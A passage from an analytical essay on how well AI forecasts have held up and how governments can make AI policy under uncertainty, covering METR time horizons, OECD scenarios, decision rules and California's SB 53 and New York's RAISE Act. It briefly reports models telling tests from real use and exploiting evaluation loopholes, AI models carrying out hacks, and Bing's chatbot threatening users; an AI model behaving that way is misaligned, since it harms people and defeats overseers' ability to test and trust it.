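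Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress up to the end of 2024, when the best systems passed 30 minutes, but it can't explain why growth was faster afterwards, when each doubling should have been harder.

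METR's latest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### Testing the OECD scenarios

In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks only four to five hours long. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026, the month Hobbs and colleagues published the scenarios. Even the low end of METR's range for the model, 5.3 hours, is above that level.

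Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also kept rising. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 in 2025, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the best models at 161 in August 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. In mathematics, Cotra had predicted in January that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top journal during 2026. By the summer AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how Cotra at first thought the prediction was clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

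A plateau could still begin in 2027, but at a much higher level than Hobbs and colleagues describe. A government that prepared for their stalled scenario would be preparing for weaker AI than its citizens can already use.

The other three scenarios are harder to tell apart. From the OECD's starting point, AI would reach 12-hour tasks in about July 2027 if progress slows, March 2027 if it continues and February 2027 if it accelerates. Opus 4.6 reached them a year before the earliest of these dates. METR had revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which may account for part of the difference. The three scenarios still differ little at that point, so a single early result shows only that all of them started too slowly.

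A change in the rate of progress is better evidence of acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the figures behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, whose models gained about 15 points a year on a combined benchmark score before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 times, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Outsiders can't fully check the underlying data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

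The pace of AI progress up to December 2026 fits the accelerating scenario best, at least for tasks whose results a computer can check. The range of things AI can do fits "progress continues" better. The accelerating scenario has AI matching or surpassing people at most or all mental work by 2030, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of these results cover robots, which are part of every OECD scenario.

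### What *AI 2027* got right and wrong

*AI 2027* tells a faster story than most of its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author, compared it to an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they saw about a 20% chance of even faster progress. Their actual forecasts could still have been right if progress turned out somewhat slower than in the story.

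| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast by about four months |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months | Too large |
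| AI finds large numbers of serious software flaws by itself | Early 2027 | Spring 2026 | Too slow by about a year |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Too fast |
| Leading company can keep out the best criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not by August 2026 | Too fast |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%. The group was assessing its own scenario, but an outside count in *AI 2027 Tracker* was broadly similar, with 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable.

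The group changed its assessment after METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. But the 80% is METR's guess, and METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were only 1.3 times. In that case AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, and the model's forecast would have been off by much less.

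The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to the end of 2029. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, notes that the team drifted towards its view that year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November everyone on the team thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but swings of a year or more within months suggest that anyone who plans around the latest date should expect it to move again.

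### Where progress came later than forecast

Forecasters have also expected progress too soon, most clearly in the use of AI in the physical world and at work. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in June 2025, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI can now match radiologists at some kinds of diagnosis, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

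Productivity forecasts have failed in a similar way. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down. Economists had expected it to cut the time that tasks took by 39%, and machine-learning researchers had expected 38%. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster. METR considers this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Their tools and work differed from those in the 2025 trial, but that trial is a good reason to be cautious about such estimates.

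*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's time horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completed in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Some gap is to be expected, because real projects often have unclear goals and depend on unwritten knowledge.

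If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only postpone the forecast, by about 20 months (five doublings at four months each). Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay. But agents are also improving at real work. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished on their own doubled between March and October 2026.

### What a track record can prove

A forecaster whose median turns out wrong may still have given sensible probabilities. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the time horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed about 40 hours. If it exceeds 100 hours, the outcome will be in the top fifth of the forecast, as one outcome in five should be even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. An outcome with a probability below 4%, like the one in the AI Futures Project's model, is stronger evidence of a mistake, if it really happened.

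Several misses may also amount to little more than one. Suppose a forecaster answers n questions and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The average error then carries about as much information as this number of independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten questions and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Reasoning models improved scores on FrontierMath, the Mathematical Olympiad and programming tests at around the same time. A forecaster who failed to foresee reasoning models would have underestimated progress on all three.

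A count of successes also leaves out how difficult the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate could be impressive or poor, depending on how likely each event seemed when the report predicted it.

Even if forecasters had predicted AI capabilities perfectly, that would not show that AI's path is fixed. No government capped the size of AI training runs in these years, so the forecasters never had to predict what would happen under a cap. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If those forecasts come true, they will show that the group understood an unrestricted race, but not how much a restriction would have changed it. Testing that would require someone to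 predict the effects of a restriction that a government later adopted.

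## Making policy when experts give no agreed probabilities

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which forecasters are right. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 20th century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Later governments could see the smog and traffic jams, but by then they had cities built around driving.

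Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He advised decision-makers to actively look for their own mistakes and to prefer choices that are easy to reverse.

The "evidence dilemma" in the Safety Reports is a version of the same problem. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk if AI suddenly became much more capable. The 2026 edition described the danger of acting early slightly differently, as entrenching measures that don't work. A company that has paid to comply with a rule may want the rule to stay, for instance because the cost deters new competitors. Regulation can therefore become hard to change too, so a government that cares about reversibility has to consider its own rules as well as the technology.

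### Three ways to choose

Suppose a government can either prepare now for advanced AI, by hiring inspectors and requiring safety measures, or wait for better evidence. The losses below are invented, and higher numbers are worse. The regret of a choice is its loss minus the loss of the best choice in the same scenario.

| | Progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
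|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss from preparing now** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| **Loss from waiting** | 0 | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| **Regret from preparing now** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Regret from waiting** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The standard method is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the government gives "continues" a 10% chance and "accelerates" 5%, which leaves 85% for the other two scenarios. Preparing has an expected loss of 0.85 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 10, or 2.6. If s is the probability that progress stalls, waiting has an expected loss of (0.85 − s) × 1 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.15 − s. Waiting is therefore better only if the probability of a stall is above 55%.

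An adviser who puts the chance of a stall at 20% and one who puts it at 50% would therefore both recommend preparing. The chance of acceleration matters much more. If it were 1% instead of 5%, with "continues" still at 10%, waiting would be better however the government divided the remaining 89%. Experts on AI often disagree by more than a factor of five about unlikely outcomes, so they may reach different recommendations when they compare expected losses.

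In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that needs no probabilities. Preparing has a maximum regret of 2 and waiting has one of 20, so under this rule the government should prepare. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on which scenarios are on the list. Without "accelerates", the maximum regret from waiting falls from 20 to 4. Adding a sufficiently terrible scenario, however unlikely, can make almost any precaution look justified.

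Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a third approach, robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions that make it fail, revise it to do acceptably under those conditions, and test it again. They consider probabilities last, asking how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan. For a water agency in southern California, the analysis showed that the existing plan failed mainly when a drier climate coincided with less groundwater and larger cuts in imported water. The agency could then watch for those conditions instead of trying to predict the climate.

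If the government in the example considers any loss above 15 unacceptable, preparing keeps losses within that limit in all four scenarios, while waiting exceeds it in one. But a real analysis would need far more than four invented scenarios, and researchers have no simulation of AI's effects as well tested as a model of a river basin. They could still test a policy in several competing models and see whether it fails in the same circumstances in each.

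So far, all three methods favour or at least allow preparing, partly because the example assumes that premature rules do little harm. The harm might be greater than 2 whenever progress stalls or slows, perhaps because the rules delay useful medicines or keep small companies out of the market. The next table shows how great the harm must be before waiting becomes the better choice.

| How the government chooses | Waiting is better if premature rules cost more than |
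|---|---|
| Expected loss, with probabilities of 40%, 45%, 10% and 5% | 2.2 |
| Expected loss, with all four scenarios equally likely | 12.5 |
| Least maximum regret | 20 |
| Least maximum regret, leaving out "accelerates" | 4 |

With the first set of probabilities, a 9% increase in the cost of premature rules is enough to reverse the decision. Under least maximum regret, the cost has to rise tenfold to reverse it. Under robust decision making with a limit of 15, neither option is acceptable once the cost passes 15, so the analysts would have to design a third.

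A cost of 2 may be about right for hiring inspectors but much too low for some restrictions. If AI Impacts' rough estimate for nuclear power is anywhere near correct, American regulators' caution led to thousands of deaths a year from dirtier fuels. People arguing about whether to "regulate AI now" are often imagining rules with very different costs, so they can disagree about regulation even if they agree about AI itself.

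### Postponing the choice without ignoring it

Better information can be worth a lot in a decision like this. If the government could learn which scenario was coming before it chose, it would lose 0, 1, 4 or 10, depending on the scenario. With the first set of probabilities in the table, the expected loss would be 1.35, compared with 2.6 for preparing without knowing. Information could therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 1.25, or almost half. Real information is incomplete, so it would help less, and it is worth nothing if it arrives after the government's last chance to prepare.

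An if-then commitment specifies in advance what a developer or government will do if AI reaches a certain capability. People who disagree about when AI will be able to help build a biological weapon may still agree on what to do if it can. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks often contain if-then commitments.

Anthropic had already used its framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how the company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 it in effect treated uncertainty as a reason to act, adding these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that they were needed, although it had not shown that the model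 could provide such help.

A trigger has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose AI would become dangerous once it could complete tasks of 100 hours, and safeguards take a year to put in place. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the government should start work when AI reaches about 30 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government should start at 12.5 hours. A government that planned for the slower rate but faced the faster one would have about seven months to put safeguards in place instead of the twelve it needs. Google DeepMind allows for this problem by setting an "alert threshold" below the level it considers critical, and Bommasani and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

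Triggers also depend on reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability. A sensible commitment would therefore specify what happens if the evaluators can't reach a conclusion.

A sunset clause deals with the opposite danger, a rule that outlives its purpose. Most laws stay in force until legislators repeal them, but a law with a sunset clause lapses on a fixed date unless they renew it. This protects against entrenched mistakes, but useful laws can also lapse if legislators are deadlocked. In 1994, for example, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it did not renew the ban in 2004. For AI, a sunset clause suits expensive restrictions based on weak evidence better than it suits reporting duties, which become more valuable as records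 accumulate.

### Laws that buy information

California and New York have passed laws that mainly require AI companies to disclose what they know. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe and what they will do about them, and they face fines if they break their own framework. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

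New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This comparison draws on the two texts, including the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 2026 | January 2027 |
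| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Reports on risks from a company's internal use of its models** | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No |
| **Review of the law** | Yearly advice on updating key definitions, from 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from 2028 |
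| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The laws make voluntary if-then commitments partly enforceable. A company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In California, this public record may discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, but SB 53 gives the state no power to forbid it.

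Computing power triggers both laws. A developer can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough substitute for capability. If training becomes 1.9 times as efficient each year, as Patel and Han's small experiments suggest, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations in five years using about 4% of the compute, far below the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation, and it ordered officials to review the definitions every year. This review is weaker than a sunset clause because legislators can ignore the resulting advice.

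The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its narrow scope a mistake. The incident was probably excluded because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the remaining one requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses almost the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help with incidents that fall outside that definition.

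A government that wants evidence before a disaster needs to hear about near misses, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of them. Even OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after the company's own models carried out a hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Much of the information will also stay inside government. Both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risks from their public-records laws, and will publish only anonymised incident totals. This makes companies franker and keeps details from hackers, but outside scientists, including those who write the international assessments, will learn less than officials.

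### How much evidence is enough

Everyone in this debate values evidence, but people disagree about who should have to produce it and what should happen in the meantime. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such demands can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before governments acted.

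Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and often work for, or receive money from, companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business interests in AI that it did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

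Their best example of how evidence can mislead is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. With a 28% chance of disaster on every launch, nine successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.72⁹). A clean record that short can't show that something is safe, and each new generation of AI models starts with no record.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them document risks. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner. They list 15 evidence-seeking measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and the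 UK one each. California's SB 53 has since added at least five in that state: internal risk assessments, published safety plans, documented security practices, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

By June 2025 the two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues accept predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, noting that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage. They use the tobacco and oil industries as warnings too, and recommend transparency, independent testing and incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper both later helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

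They still differ in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for old problems. But Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, who argued that governments should not create new rules until they understand the marginal risk. If companies hold most of the information needed to measure that risk, they could then postpone regulation indefinitely by withholding it.

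Casper and colleagues are right about reporting duties, which cost little and are easy to repeal, but they go too far in calling the downside of such rules "practically negligible". SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from internal use, so a cautious lawyer might recommend fewer or vaguer assessments. The caution in the 2024 paper makes more sense for expensive restrictions that would be hard to undo, as long as governments prepare those restrictions before they need them.

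Even a government that asks for evidence may get most of it from the industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, distinguishes issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, from honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. It also describes "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than the regulator can check. Agencies with their own engineers and test results would be harder to capture.

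### Have the assessments changed any decisions?

GO-Science recommends three ways for British officials to use its scenarios:

- **Backcasting:** officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence.
- **Stress testing:** they try a policy in all five scenarios, note where it fails and who loses, and look for actions that help in several of them.
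- **Considering shocks:** they ask what would happen if something they rely on went wrong. In one example, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses.

Stress testing is close to robust decision making, but it uses five scenarios instead of thousands of simulations. GO-Science justifies scenarios partly by arguing that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. This is too strong for AI, since one measurement in February 2026 made the OECD's stalled scenario out of date. Officials can use new data to decide when to drop a scenario, even though they can't use it to learn what other governments will choose.

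GO-Science also reports that departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to test their policies. Its one detailed case is the Department of Health and Social Care, whose staff interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about three of the scenarios. They analysed the transcripts for common themes and used the results to improve the scenarios. GO-Science doesn't name a health policy that changed as a result. The exercise is evidence that officials use the scenarios, but not yet that the scenarios change decisions, although it may have influenced officials' thinking in ways that are hard to trace.

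California is a clearer case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report built directly on the International AI Safety Report and quoted its evidence dilemma as a reason to collect more evidence. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 that drew on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final law cites the experts' report twice in its findings, and New York then rewrote its law to resemble California's.

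This is good evidence that an international assessment reached legislators, but weaker evidence that it changed what they wanted. SB 1047 already required safety plans and incident reports and protected whistleblowers, and Wiener had written it before the California experts began work. He also had a political reason to cite the experts, because Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, had chosen them. Their report's main effect may have been to give Newsom a version of the bill he could sign.

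Legislators also left out the independent assessments of companies' safety claims that the experts had recommended. An analysis by the California State Assembly in July 2025 describes an amendment requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. The law Newsom signed in September has no such requirement. Companies must explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any.
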